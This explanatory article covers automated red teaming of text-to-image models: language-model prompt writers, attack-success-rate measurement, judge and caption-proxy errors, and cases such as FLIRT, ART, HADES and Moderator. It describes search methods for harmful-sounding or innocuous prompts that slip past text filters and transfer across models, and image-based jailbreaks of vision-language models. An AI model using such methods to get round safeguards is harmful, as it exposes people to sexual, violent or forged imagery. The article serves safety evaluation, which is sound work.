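# Automated searches for harmful output from text-to-image models, and how captions and classifiers score the harm

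## What is being tested when a text-to-image model is checked for harmful images?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. People use these models to make advertisements, book covers, party invitations and jokes. They create 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT and its sister products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Some users also want images that providers forbid, such as a sexual image of a real person or a forged photograph of a riot. Companies and outside researchers therefore practise red teaming, which means deliberately testing a system to find out when it produces output it should not.

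Much of this testing is now automated. A language model writes a prompt, the text-to-image model generates an image from it, and a program scores the result for harm. The language model then uses the score to revise the prompt, often over many rounds. In some of these systems, the program scores only a caption of the image.

Such a test usually produces a single figure, the attack success rate (ASR), which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the fraction of attacks judged successful. Readers can interpret this figure only if they know which parts of the system the tester left switched on and what counted as a successful attack.

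### From prompt to image

Most of the models in this literature are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real, captioned images until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise so that it can be removed. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers that guides each step towards an image that matches the prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of downloadable models, works on a compressed version of the image, which reduces the computation needed.

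The same prompt gives a different picture on each run because the starting noise changes. A tester therefore learns little from one harmless image.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field has begun to move from pure diffusion towards multimodal language models, which handle text and produce images within one system and follow complicated prompts much better. The safety questions are the same for both designs, but the answers can differ a good deal.

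### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can check the prompt, train the model to be safer, or check the finished image. Papers divide the options slightly differently. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) lists filtering the training data, changing the model after training, and filtering outputs, while *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) adds guidance during image generation.

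A prompt check runs before the image is generated. A classifier or a language model reads the request and rejects it if it appears to break the rules. This takes little compute, but the check uses only the text, and it can reject harmless requests too. *SPOT* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that two guard models, LatentGuard and GuardT2I, frequently returned black images for harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

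Safety training changes what the network can draw. The provider may remove harmful pictures from the training data, or train the finished model further so that it avoids them. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, report that researchers found hateful material and child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and that version 1.5 of the model was trained on it before anyone cleaned it. Safety training has an advantage over a filter because it stays in place when someone downloads the model, but further training can weaken it. In the same study, Juggernaut-XL, a community-modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, produced sexual content in 25 of 50 images made from sexual prompts, compared with 16 of 50 for the original.

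The last safeguard is a classifier that examines the finished image and withholds it if it breaks the rules. The open-source release of Stable Diffusion includes such a classifier, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch it off.

Commercial products combine these layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the predecessor of the company's current image model, describes filters on the training data, a language-model check on each request, a monitor that examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and a check on the output before the user sees it.

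### The bare model and the whole product

Running a model with every filter switched off shows what the network itself will draw when asked. Leng and colleagues test this way to measure the underlying model's tendencies rather than the quality of its added safeguards. Giakoumoglou and colleagues do the same with five open models. Human raters checked 1,500 of the resulting images and found violent content in 89.2% of those made from prompts for gore and sexual content in 47.6% of those made from sexual prompts. This test is realistic for a downloadable model, because a malicious user can remove the filters as easily as a researcher can.

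A test of the whole product measures what reaches a user. OpenAI tested its system with prompts that staff had designed to produce forbidden images. With the larger of the two 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that the user would have seen. OpenAI warns that the rates do not represent ordinary traffic and that the automated labels may contain errors.

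The breakdown by category is more informative than the total. For sexual prompts, only 10.4% ended in a safe image, while the safeguards blocked 89.1% and missed 0.52%. For political prompts, 90.4% ended in a safe image and the safeguards blocked 9.2%. In both categories, well under 1% of prompts produced a visible unsafe image, but for sexual prompts this was almost entirely because of blocking. These figures do not show how the model would behave without safeguards, because the "blocked" column combines prompts stopped before generation with finished images withheld afterwards.

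The open models' 89.2% for gore is about 140 times OpenAI's 0.64% for violence and gore, but that does not mean the open models are 140 times as dangerous. The two tests used different prompts and different judges. Most importantly, OpenAI's figure is for a network with several filters around it, while the 89.2% is for a network alone.

The same problem can arise within one table. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on plain text-to-image requests of 26.4% for GPT-5, 44.0% for Gemini 2.5 and 73.1% for the open model Qwen-Image. It also distinguishes system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model itself declines in words. On image requests, every refusal by the two commercial systems was at the system level. The gap between 26.4% and 73.1% therefore cannot show that OpenAI's network is itself less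 prone to producing harmful images than Qwen's. The "target model" in these tests is the text-to-image model together with whatever filters the tester left around it.

### What counts as harm

The usual categories are sexual content, violence, self-harm, hate, stereotypes and deception. Hate covers symbols and slogans directed against a group, while a stereotype can degrade a group without any slogan. Deception covers forged pictures of real people and events. Such an image may look innocent, since the harm lies in what somebody does with it. *FVH-Bench* (2026) calls this kind of harm functional.

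Research groups categorize harmful images differently. Giakoumoglou and colleagues test five categories, including stereotypes. Leng and colleagues also use five, including "disturbing" and "political" images, but have no separate category for stereotypes or self-harm. Lee and colleagues use seven categories for images, split into fifteen subcategories.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the success criterion, meaning the definition of harm that the test is supposed to apply. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues gave their models prompts about self-harm, raters found self-harm in 34.5% of the images and violence in 71.9%. The models had often drawn general gore instead of the self-injury requested, so counting violence rather than self-harm would roughly double the success rate for the same images.

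A criterion also needs a threshold. The raters in that study rated images on a four-point scale (none, mild, moderate, extreme), and the headline results count even mild cases as unsafe. By that threshold, 46.0% of the images from hate prompts were hateful. The figure drops to 27.6% if only moderate and extreme cases are counted.

Chouldechova and colleagues, who write mainly about language models, treat the criterion as the ideal ruling a careful expert would make on whether an output breaks the provider's policy. They also point out that a precise definition of harm can still be useless, such as one that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful.

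### Not blocked, returned, harmful

Papers sometimes merge three outcomes that should be kept separate: the safeguards did not block the prompt, the model returned an image, and the image is harmful by the stated criterion.

A bakery offers customers a text-to-image service and forbids pictures of lit candles. A tester sends 100 requests for a birthday cake with lit candles. A prompt check blocks 20 of them. Of the 80 that get through, 10 end in an error or a withheld image, and 70 return a picture. Of those pictures, 28 show a lit candle. The others show unlit candles, a cake without candles, or an icing-coloured smear.

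For 100 requests, a tester who counts unblocked prompts reports a success rate of 80%. Counting returned images gives 70%, and counting images of burning candles gives 28%. Dividing those 28 images by the 70 returned, instead of by the 100 requests, gives 40%. All four figures are correct, and a careless author could report any of them as the "attack success rate".

Real models also produce smeared images. Leng and colleagues took 50 unsafe prompts with complicated wording and asked each model for ten images per prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 80.0% of the images came out damaged, with black patches, illegible text or meaningless shapes. When the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, 75.5% still came out damaged, so the cause was the model's failure to follow the prompt rather than a safety measure. Their classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe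 prompts as safe. The model therefore looks unprotected if every returned image is counted, but fairly safe if only harmful images are. A model that follows prompts better would lose this protection.

Some benchmarks score the possible outcomes separately. *FVH-Bench* measures how often a model refuses, how well the image matches the prompt, and how harmful the image is. The eleven models it tested refused only 2.45% of requests on average, but only seven had harm scores above 4 out of 5 on more than half of their images. Counting refusals alone would not have shown this difference.

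### Judges, proxies and their errors

A judge decides whether each output meets the criterion. The judge may be a person, a classifier, a language model, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Leng and colleagues use OpenAI's moderation service, and Lee and colleagues average the verdicts of three multimodal models. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that testers want to know success according to the criterion. The judge's verdicts only approximate this.

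Automatic judges usually rely on a harm proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the harm itself. For the bakery, the proxy might be the amount of bright orange in the picture. That would catch many flames, but it would also flag marmalade and miss a candle in a black-and-white photograph. A caption proxy is a harm score given to a text description of the image and used as the image's own score.

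*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) shows how verdicts turn into a rate. Its judge flags an image if either of two detectors reacts: Q16, a general classifier of inappropriate images, or NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts. Write $b_{i,k}=1$ if the judge flags image $k$ of prompt $i$, and $0$ otherwise. With $N$ prompts and $K$ images for each, there are two natural rates:

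$$R_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_{i,k} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k} b_{i,k}$$

A harm rate can be the share of all images that the judge flags, or the share of prompts with at least one flagged image. If ten prompts each yield ten images and the judge flags one image per prompt, the first rate is 10% and the second is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of success rates are not valid, partly because of differences like this.

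The judge's own mistakes add to this. Suppose the bakery runs an automatic judge on its 70 pictures, and an employee then looks at every one to determine the correct label.

| | Judge flags the picture | Judge passes the picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit candle | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| No lit candle | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Total | 35 | 35 | 70 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of forbidden pictures that the judge flags (21 of 28, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of permitted pictures that it flags (14 of 42, or 33%). Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are forbidden (21 of 35, or 60%).

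Precision depends heavily on how common the forbidden pictures are. Suppose the bakery runs the same judge over a month of ordinary orders, where 28 of 4,228 pictures show lit candles. At the same recall and false positive rate, the judge flags 21 pictures correctly and 1,400 wrongly, so precision falls to about 1.5%. A judge that works reasonably well on a set of attack prompts can therefore be unusable as a filter on everyday traffic.

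Precision and recall also determine how far a reported success rate differs from the true one. The judge flagged 35 pictures where 28 were forbidden, so the tester would report 35% of requests instead of 28%. In general, the reported rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision, here a factor of 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25. The reported rate can also be too low. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation service with human labels for sexual content, its precision was 98.2% and its recall 30.4%, so a tester who relied on it for those images would have reported less than a third of the rate that people found.

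## What does the language model do in an automated search?

In an automated search, a language model called the prompt writer writes the requests that a person would otherwise have to think up. In each round, it proposes a prompt and then receives some information about the result. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the tester's budget of rounds or images runs out.

The information the judge returns limits how much the prompt writer can improve. In the example of the bakery that forbids pictures of lit candles, a bare "no" doesn't show whether the candles were unlit, missing, or melted into a smear, but a written comment on the picture would. Published systems vary widely in how much information they return.

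### What goes back to the prompt writer

In *FLIRT*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) set out to automate testing that people had mostly done by hand. A language model writes new prompts based on a handful of examples. Two image classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, give a yes or no on each resulting picture, which determines whether the newest prompt is added to the examples. One variant uses the classifiers' probability scores instead, so the search can keep the strongest prompts rather than just the latest successful ones.

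The scoring variant usually reached the highest success rates, but it tended to repeat prompts. Against one safety-modified version of Stable Diffusion, 90.8% of its prompts led to a flagged image, but only 30.8% of the prompts were unique, so the success rate partly reflects repeats.

*ART* (2024) looks for harmless-sounding prompts that produce harmful images. A vision-language model examines each image together with its prompt and writes instructions for changing the prompt, and a separate language model carries them out. These written instructions guide the search, and the judges score everything only after the last round.

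*Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single vision-language model both to review each attempt and to write the next prompt. The system is meant to need fewer rounds to find prompts that produce harmful images. The model receives the image and the judges' verdicts on both the prompt and the image, then writes an assessment of the last attempt, followed by advice and the next prompt.

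Xu and colleagues also compared the three systems on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each system produced 560 prompts, and a prompt succeeded if it led to an unsafe image within five generations. In the second column, the prompt also had to pass a set of text classifiers.

| | Unsafe image | Unsafe image from a prompt that passes the text check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts, unrevised | 30.4% | 28.0% |
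| FLIRT | 70.0% | 31.8% |
| ART | 56.4% | 50.9% |
| Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration | 77.9% | 76.6% |

FLIRT beats ART in the first column but does much worse in the second, because many of its prompts are open requests for forbidden content. *ART* leaves FLIRT out of its own comparison for that reason. This is a little unfair, because FLIRT has an option to favour mild wording. When Mehrabi and colleagues turned it on in a test against plain Stable Diffusion, the share of toxic prompts fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, and the success rate fell from 93.2% to 53.6%.

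### Deliberate attackers and unlucky users

Most red teaming simulates a user who wants a forbidden image and keeps trying to get it. *ART* studies users who ask for something innocent and receive something violent or sexual. These users far outnumber malicious ones, and checking prompts does little to protect them because their prompts contain nothing harmful to detect.

A search works well for testing whether an attacker can obtain a harmful image at all with reasonable effort. For ordinary users, the tester needs to know how often harmful images appear by accident, which depends on what people actually type.

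A search cannot show how often people get harmful images by accident, even if every prompt it finds sounds innocent. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56.25% of ART's prompts passed the text check and led to a harmful image in five tries. In the same experiment, only 16 of 255 ordinary captions from the COCO photographs (6.3%) did so, and the paper attributes even these mainly to oversensitive detectors. The 6.3% does not estimate the accident rate in a commercial product either, because COCO captions are tamer than many things people ask for and the experiment ran without the usual safety filters.

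Even a low accident rate would matter. OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week, so one accident per million images would mean 4,000 accidents a week.

You also can't tell from a prompt's wording which kind of user is using it. Xu and colleagues look for much the same prompts as ART does, but they value them for slipping past the text filter. A 2026 case involving ChatGPT shows how easily the two kinds of user can be confused. Testers at Mindgard, a British security company, obtained graphic and sexualised images from it. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was most alarmed that the prompt had contained no specific instructions for such content, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*. But the testers had slightly altered a prompt that was already circulating widely, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S**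 Crime Scene' Images* reports. The wording may have been innocent, but the people typing it were security testers looking for weaknesses. OpenAI added protections after the BBC contacted it.

### Why the judge matters more than in a fixed test

In a fixed test, the tester chooses the prompts beforehand and the judge only marks the results. OpenAI used one fixed set of adversarial prompts on both its 2.0 and 2.5 image systems. The share of prompts ending in a visible unsafe image was 1.64% for 2.0 and 1.09% for the larger 2.5 model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The judge may have made mistakes there too, but they could not change which prompts came next.

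In many searches, the judge's score helps to choose the next prompt and also supplies the final success rate, so an error in the score can affect both.

Even without any learning, repeated attempts magnify a judge's false alarms. Suppose the bakery's model never draws a lit candle, and the judge wrongly flags one picture in twenty. A fixed test with one picture per request reports a success rate of about 5%. Now let a search try up to 20 pictures per request and stop at the first flag. If $f$ is the false positive rate, $n$ is the number of pictures and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

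$$1-(1-f)^n = 1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The search reports a success rate of 64% against a model that never broke the rule.

Real searches also learn from earlier attempts. Xu and colleagues' success rate rose from 38.2% before any revision to 88.6% after five rounds. Better prompts presumably account for much of the rise, but the detectors also had more chances to wrongly flag an image as harmful, and the success rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

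When the prompt writer learns from the judge's flags, the judge's errors can have a larger effect on the search. If the bakery's judge mistakes marmalade for flame, it flags the first marmalade cake, and the prompt writer proposes more marmalade. In a fixed test, marmalade would stay as rare as it was in the original prompts. If the judge also misses candles in black-and-white pictures, the prompt writer gets no signal to try more of them, so the search may abandon a real weakness just after finding it.

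Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether FLIRT could withstand a faulty judge by randomly flipping some of the classifiers' verdicts. With 20% flipped, the scoring variant still had a success rate of 77.6%, compared with 40.5% for an older method. This result is reassuring only about random errors, which don't depend on what the image shows and so leave no pattern for the prompt writer to exploit. Systematic errors do leave a pattern, and *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) finds that judges common in earlier work either miss real violations or reward harmless borderline images.

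One remedy is to use one judge to guide the search and a different one to measure its success. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes this separation in its design, but the separation is incomplete because Gemma3-4B both guides the search and is one of several models used to report success.

ART's separation is incomplete in a similar way. Its judges stay out of the loop, but three of the six image detectors that score the results had earlier helped select the training data for the prompt writer and its adviser. ART includes the other three because the system might overfit to the first three.

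Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration uses the same verdicts to guide its search and to decide whether it has succeeded. Its lead over ART in the table may therefore come partly from a better fit with the detectors. Xu and colleagues attribute ART's weaker results partly to a lack of feedback, but ART's prompt writer does get advice after every image, though not the judges' verdicts.

Testers could avoid some of these problems by having people judge every image, but that would be slow. Mehrabi and colleagues also prefer classifiers because judging the images would expose people to disturbing material.

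### What developers gain, and what authors hold back

Amazon, whose researchers built FLIRT, adapted it to test its own models. As Amazon (2025) explains in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, fixed benchmarks test how a model handles people who openly ask for forbidden content, while red teaming covers people who disguise the request. Human evaluators supply the first prompts and the loop generates many more, so the testing is easy to repeat. The company then collects examples similar to the failures for further training. It also adds the testers' findings to its internal benchmarks so that it notices if an old fault returns.

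Amazon uses the same loop to look for false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request. This is a useful check on the test for harmful output, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

Automation can also follow human testing. OpenAI's (2025) addendum on GPT-4o's image generation says that outside testers first attacked the system by hand. The company then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated evaluation that separately measures unsafe output and excessive refusal.

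Developers can also use the discovered prompts directly. *GenBreak* (2025) suggests training prompt filters on them. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop to make images safer instead. A vision-language model reads the prompt and looks at the resulting image, then revises the prompt for the next image. Seeing the image helps it avoid needless changes to prompts that were already safe.

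A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is as useful to an attacker as to a developer, and it remains useful after one developer fixes one model. Of the prompts that FLIRT found against plain Stable Diffusion, 54.7% also produced flagged images on the version with the strongest safety setting. Xu and colleagues took prompts that succeeded on one of four open models, tried them on the others, and measured success rates between 70.3% and 88.5%. A researcher who warns only one company before publishing may therefore still expose several other companies' models to attack.

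Authors disagree about how freely to share such material. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could exploit FLIRT, but they released the code because they believe the benefits for safety testing outweigh the risk. Xu and colleagues released both code and data, but *GenBreak* requires contact details and a stated purpose before granting access to its datasets or models. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 gives success rates by category but omits the prompts used to measure them.

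*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) studies a related problem, images that lead a model to write harmful text. Anyone can download the judge's scores, but selected test images and the model's exact answers are in a controlled-access archive. With the scores alone, an outsider can recompute the success rate but cannot check whether those scores are correct.

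## How can a caption stand in for an image when harm is scored?

The three searches compared above all use judges that examine the image. With a caption proxy, one model describes the image, and a language model rates the description for harm without access to the image. This works only if the description includes the harmful content and the language model recognises it as harmful.

### A score made for another purpose

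The explicit caption proxy comes from HADES, a method that Li, Guo and colleagues presented in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024). They tested whether images make vision-language models more likely to answer harmful requests, and used a text-to-image model only to produce the images.

In each round, LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, captioned the newest image. GPT-4 then rated the caption for harm from 1 to 10 and explained its rating. The caption, rating and explanation went back to the prompt writer.

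The one reason Li and colleagues give for scoring the caption is that harm is easier to quantify in text than in an image. They cite no experiment to support this. It may have been true of their tools, since the version of GPT-4 they used as a judge accepted only text. But GPT-4V, which accepts images, was among the models they tested, so they could have tried scoring the images directly.

It's also unclear what a high score means. One sample rating in the judge's instructions gives a 7 to a caption about a man in camouflage sitting with a rifle among other weapons. Such a picture could come from a news report or a war film. The scale seems to measure how menacing a scene sounds rather than whether the image breaks a provider's rules.

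Scoring a caption instead of the image made more sense in its original setting than it does in tests of text-to-image models. LLaVA-1.5 wrote the original captions and was also one of the models under attack, so its captions were a reasonable guide to how a picture might affect it. A caption is a weaker guide when the concern is what a person will see, because it includes only what another model detected.

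### What the HADES results support

Li and colleagues showed vision-language models images from successive rounds, along with harmful requests. Every model they compared gave harmful answers more often when shown images from later rounds. If harmful images provoke harmful answers, this result suggests that the caption score guided the search toward more harmful images.

The support is indirect because the paper reports success by round, not by caption score. Readers can't tell whether an image that scored 9 drew more harmful answers than one from the same round that scored 4.

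The link between harmful images and harmful answers is also weaker than it first appears. In an earlier experiment, the researchers gave the models 750 harmful instructions in three ways: alone, with a blank image, and with a harmful picture from the web. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26.1% of the instructions alone, 54.1% with the blank image and 68.1% with the harmful picture. Adding a blank image accounted for two thirds of the total increase. The remaining 14 percentage points may not be due to the pictures' harmfulness either, because the researchers chose each picture to match the subject of its instruction.

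The generated images have the same problem. Adding them to otherwise identical requests raised Gemini Pro Vision's rate of harmful answers from 51.3% to 71.6%, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the images always showed scenes relevant to the request and so gave the models extra context. A later image might work better because it shows the subject more clearly, even if it is no more harmful. The experiment didn't include relevant but harmless pictures, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

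The paper does not compare the caption scores with human ratings of the images. Its only human check was of the separate judge that marked the models' written answers. Three people labelled answers from LLaVA-1.5, and the success rates from their labels were within 3.4 percentage points of the automatic rates in every category, which is decent evidence that this judge is reliable.

Li and colleagues nevertheless used the caption scores as labels when they built a defence. They trained LLaVA-1.5 to refuse to caption images that scored 5 or more. If someone later used this safer model as a captioner, it would refuse to describe a harmful image, and a text judge could easily rate the refusal as harmless.

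### Moderator

The second public case does concern text-to-image models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) built *Moderator*, a system that lets an administrator write a policy about what a model should not generate and then alters the model to follow it. They knew of no automatic criterion for comparing the images from before and after the change, so they used two approximations.

The original and altered image models were compared on two measures. For the first, a model called BLIP wrote a caption for each image, and the language model Vicuna-7b rated the caption for harm from 0 to 10. The second used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. On ten harmful prompts, the average harm rating was above 7 for the original models and below 4 for the altered ones. The CLIP match between prompt and image fell from over 0.75 to under 0.10.

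Here the caption score only measured the result, whereas in HADES it steered the search.

The two measures also make up for some of each other's weaknesses. CLIP scores the image itself, so the drop in its score is evidence that the forbidden content became rarer in the images and not just in the captions. But CLIP measures how well an image matches the prompt, not how harmful it is, so it would give a low score to a meaningless smear as well as to a pleasant, harmless picture.

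Moderator's harm rating depends on both the caption and the suspected risk given to Vicuna, such as the type of content the policy was meant to prevent. If that risk is violence, Vicuna may interpret an ambiguous caption as violent, which could be one reason the altered models' ratings were not closer to zero. The researchers could have tested this by giving Vicuna captions of ordinary photographs with the same risk labels. The labels are less likely to explain the drop in ratings if each prompt kept its label before and after the models were altered.

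Wang and colleagues did not compare the ratings with human judgements of the images. They asked 32 people to try to get forbidden content from an altered model, and 65% had not succeeded after 15 attempts. This is useful evidence that the system works, but it can't validate the harm ratings, because the researchers had replaced the harmful targets with harmless ones, such as a cat instead of a snake, to protect the participants.

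Wang and colleagues modelled their judge on earlier work in which language models scored chatbots' answers. In that work, the models judged the text itself. A language model that is excellent at spotting dangerous answers might still do badly here, because the caption may have left out the dangerous part of the picture.

### What the text judge cannot recover

Write $x$ for an image, $c(x)$ for its caption and $h$ for the text judge. The caption proxy gives the image the score

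$$s(x)=h(c(x)).$$

If two images have the same caption, they get the same score:

$$c(x_1)=c(x_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad h(c(x_1))=h(c(x_2)).$$

Suppose the bakery that forbids pictures of lit candles has two images, one with lit candles and one with unlit candles. The captioner describes both as "a birthday cake with candles on a wooden table". The judge must pass both or flag both, so it gets one wrong. A better judge wouldn't help, because the caption omits whether the candles are lit.

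This sets a minimum error for any judge. Suppose 100 images share that caption and 30 of them show lit candles. A judge that passes them all makes 30 mistakes, and one that flags them all makes 70. In general, let $q_t$ be the share of images that have caption $t$, and let $p_t$ be the share of those images that are harmful. Then

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \sum_t q_t\,\min(p_t,\,1-p_t).$$

The error can reach zero only if no caption covers both harmful and harmless images.

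When two images have the same caption, extra information helps tell them apart only if it differs between them. Moderator's risk label can't separate them if both images have the same label. Several captions of the same image might work better, since one may mention a detail, such as a flame, that the others omit.

A harm score for a caption also can't show whether the caption is true. *SafeCap* trains vision-language models to describe the safety-relevant parts of an image before they answer a question about it. One of its judges rates each caption without access to the image, and Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that this rating measures how much the caption describes, not whether the description is correct. The judge would therefore count an invented flame as useful detail.

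### How the errors combine

The following figures are invented. Captions mention the harm for 70% of harmful images and wrongly mention harm for 4% of harmless ones. The text judge flags 90% of the captions that mention harm and 5% of those that don't. A tester runs the captioner and the judge on 10,000 images, 10% of which are harmful.

| | Harmful images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |
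| Caption mentions harm | 700 | 360 |
| Flagged after a mention | 630 | 324 |
| Caption does not mention harm | 300 | 8,640 |
| Flagged without a mention | 15 | 432 |
| All flagged | 645 | 756 |

The recall, false positive rate and precision are

$$\text{recall}=0.70\times0.90+0.30\times0.05=0.645,$$

$$\text{false positive rate}=0.04\times0.90+0.96\times0.05=0.084,$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{645}{645+756}\approx0.46.$$

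The tester misses more than a third of the harmful images, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. Someone who tested only the text judge would have seen it flag 90% of captions that describe harm and 5% of those that don't, and might have concluded that the whole system was ready to use.

The gap between recall and the false positive rate is a convenient measure of how well a judge separates harmful images from harmless ones. For a caption proxy of this kind, it is the product of the gaps at the two steps:

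$$(0.70-0.04)\times(0.90-0.05)=0.66\times0.85=0.561.$$

Two steps that each work fairly well can therefore give a mediocre result together.

Captions that don't mention the harm account for 285 of the 355 harmful images missed. A perfect text judge, which flags every caption that mentions harm and no others, would raise recall only from 64.5% to 70%. If the captioner instead mentioned the harm for 95% of harmful images and the judge stayed the same, recall would rise to about 86%.

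The errors also make the overall rate look too high when harm is rare and too low when it is common. In this example, the tester would report that 14% of the images are harmful when the true figure is 10%. If 60% were harmful, the tester would report about 42% using the same proxy, so a sixfold difference between the two sets would appear threefold.

The calculation treats every caption as either mentioning the harm or not, but a caption can suggest harm without naming it, and a good judge may infer the harm. The four rates will also vary by category of harm, since a captioner that reliably mentions blood may not recognise a hate symbol.

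### Why testers still use captions

Captions can reduce computation, particularly when testers reuse them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *CaptionQA* to measure how much useful information captions keep. In their setup, a language model used only the captions to answer 33,027 questions about 657 images, which took 25 minutes on a single graphics processor. A red team could similarly caption its images once and rescore the captions whenever the policy changes. The benefit is less obvious for an image that needs only one verdict, because the caption method uses two models where a vision-language judge would use one.

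Another reason to use captions is that language models have had a lot of safety training on text. Ma, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier defence, ECSO, that turns images into text so that a model can apply this training. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) reports that replacing images with captions did not improve the safety of two vision-language models and helped a third only slightly, partly because the captions missed small but dangerous details.

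SafeCap is designed to improve the captions. During training, a language model that can't see the image answers the user's question from the caption, and the captioner answers it too. The captioner earns a reward for a detailed caption if the two answers agree on how safe the situation is. This encourages captions that contain what a text judge needs, but the answers can also agree because both models missed the danger.

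The text judges in both HADES and Moderator explain their ratings, which gives a tester more information than a number alone. A vision-language judge can also write reasons, so this advantage isn't specific to captions. A text judge's explanation also concerns only the caption. If the caption mentions a flame that isn't in the picture, the judge may give a well-reasoned explanation for flagging it.

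The stronger argument is that captions are easy to search, store and check. If a caption mentions a lit candle and the judge passes it, an auditor can see the mistake without opening the image. But the auditor can't spot the mistake from the text if the caption leaves out the candle. In the invented example, a text-only audit could find at most the 70 misses whose captions mentioned harm, and would overlook the other 285.

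Captions may also spare auditors from looking at disturbing pictures. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied moderators who review such material for online platforms. In both of their samples, about 26% of the moderators had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% had probable depression. The researchers see similar risks emerging in AI red teaming. They also found that workplace culture and ways of coping mattered, so exposure alone doesn't explain the risk.

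A written description may still harm the person who reads it. *HateBuffer* (2025), which studies ways to protect moderators from hate speech, notes that regular exposure to offensive content is a heavy psychological burden, and much of that content is text. Research is divided on whether pictures provoke stronger emotions than words. *From Abstract Symbols to Emotional (In-)Sights* describes earlier claims that they do, while the brain-imaging study *Emotional Picture and Word Processing* found no general advantage for pictures. That study used only positive material, so its result may not apply to images of violence.

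An image can also be made less distressing to view. *HateBuffer* describes an experiment in which moderators who viewed images in greyscale and with blurring reported better emotional responses and did their work just as well. Unlike a caption, a blurred picture still lets the auditor catch some of the captioner's mistakes.

A tester can score the caption and the image together. The safety system for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, scanned video frames and audio transcripts as well as written descriptions of each scene, so two videos with identical descriptions could receive different verdicts. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the combined checks caught 95.1% of unsafe videos in the violence and gore category and 99.7% in self-harm, but it doesn't give separate results for the descriptions.

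## What does a caption leave out or add?

A text judge sees only the caption, so its verdict depends on which details the captioner writes down and how it words them.

### How a caption changes the evidence

The pictures in this table are mild, but the same errors can occur with harmful images.

| Error | Picture | Caption | Effect on a harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A cake with lit candles, where the rules forbid them | "A cake on a wooden table" | Too low |
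| Softened wording | Two children fighting over a toy | "Two children playing with a toy" | Too low |
| Invented detail | A cake with unlit candles | "A cake with glowing candles" | Too high |
| Lost degree | A knee with a deep, bleeding graze | "A child with a hurt knee" | Same as for a faint scratch |
| Unread text | A birthday card with an insult on the front | "A colourful birthday card" | Too low |
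| Lost tone | A cartoon mocking a boy who has dropped his ice cream | "A boy looking at a dropped ice cream" | Too low |

Omission and softened wording can produce very similar captions, but they need different fixes. A captioner that missed a flame needs better image recognition, while one that detected the flame but called it "a warm glow" may only need different instructions.

Definitions of harm usually include a threshold, and a judge can't apply it if the caption describes what is in the picture but not how bad it looks. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a harmless description of an operating theatre that leads to a disturbing picture of surgery.

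Some captions leave out tone by design. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a captioner that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built for moderating videos. The paper's benchmark instructs captioners not to describe feelings or atmosphere. This probably keeps the captions factual, but a judge reading them may be unable to tell mockery from sympathy.

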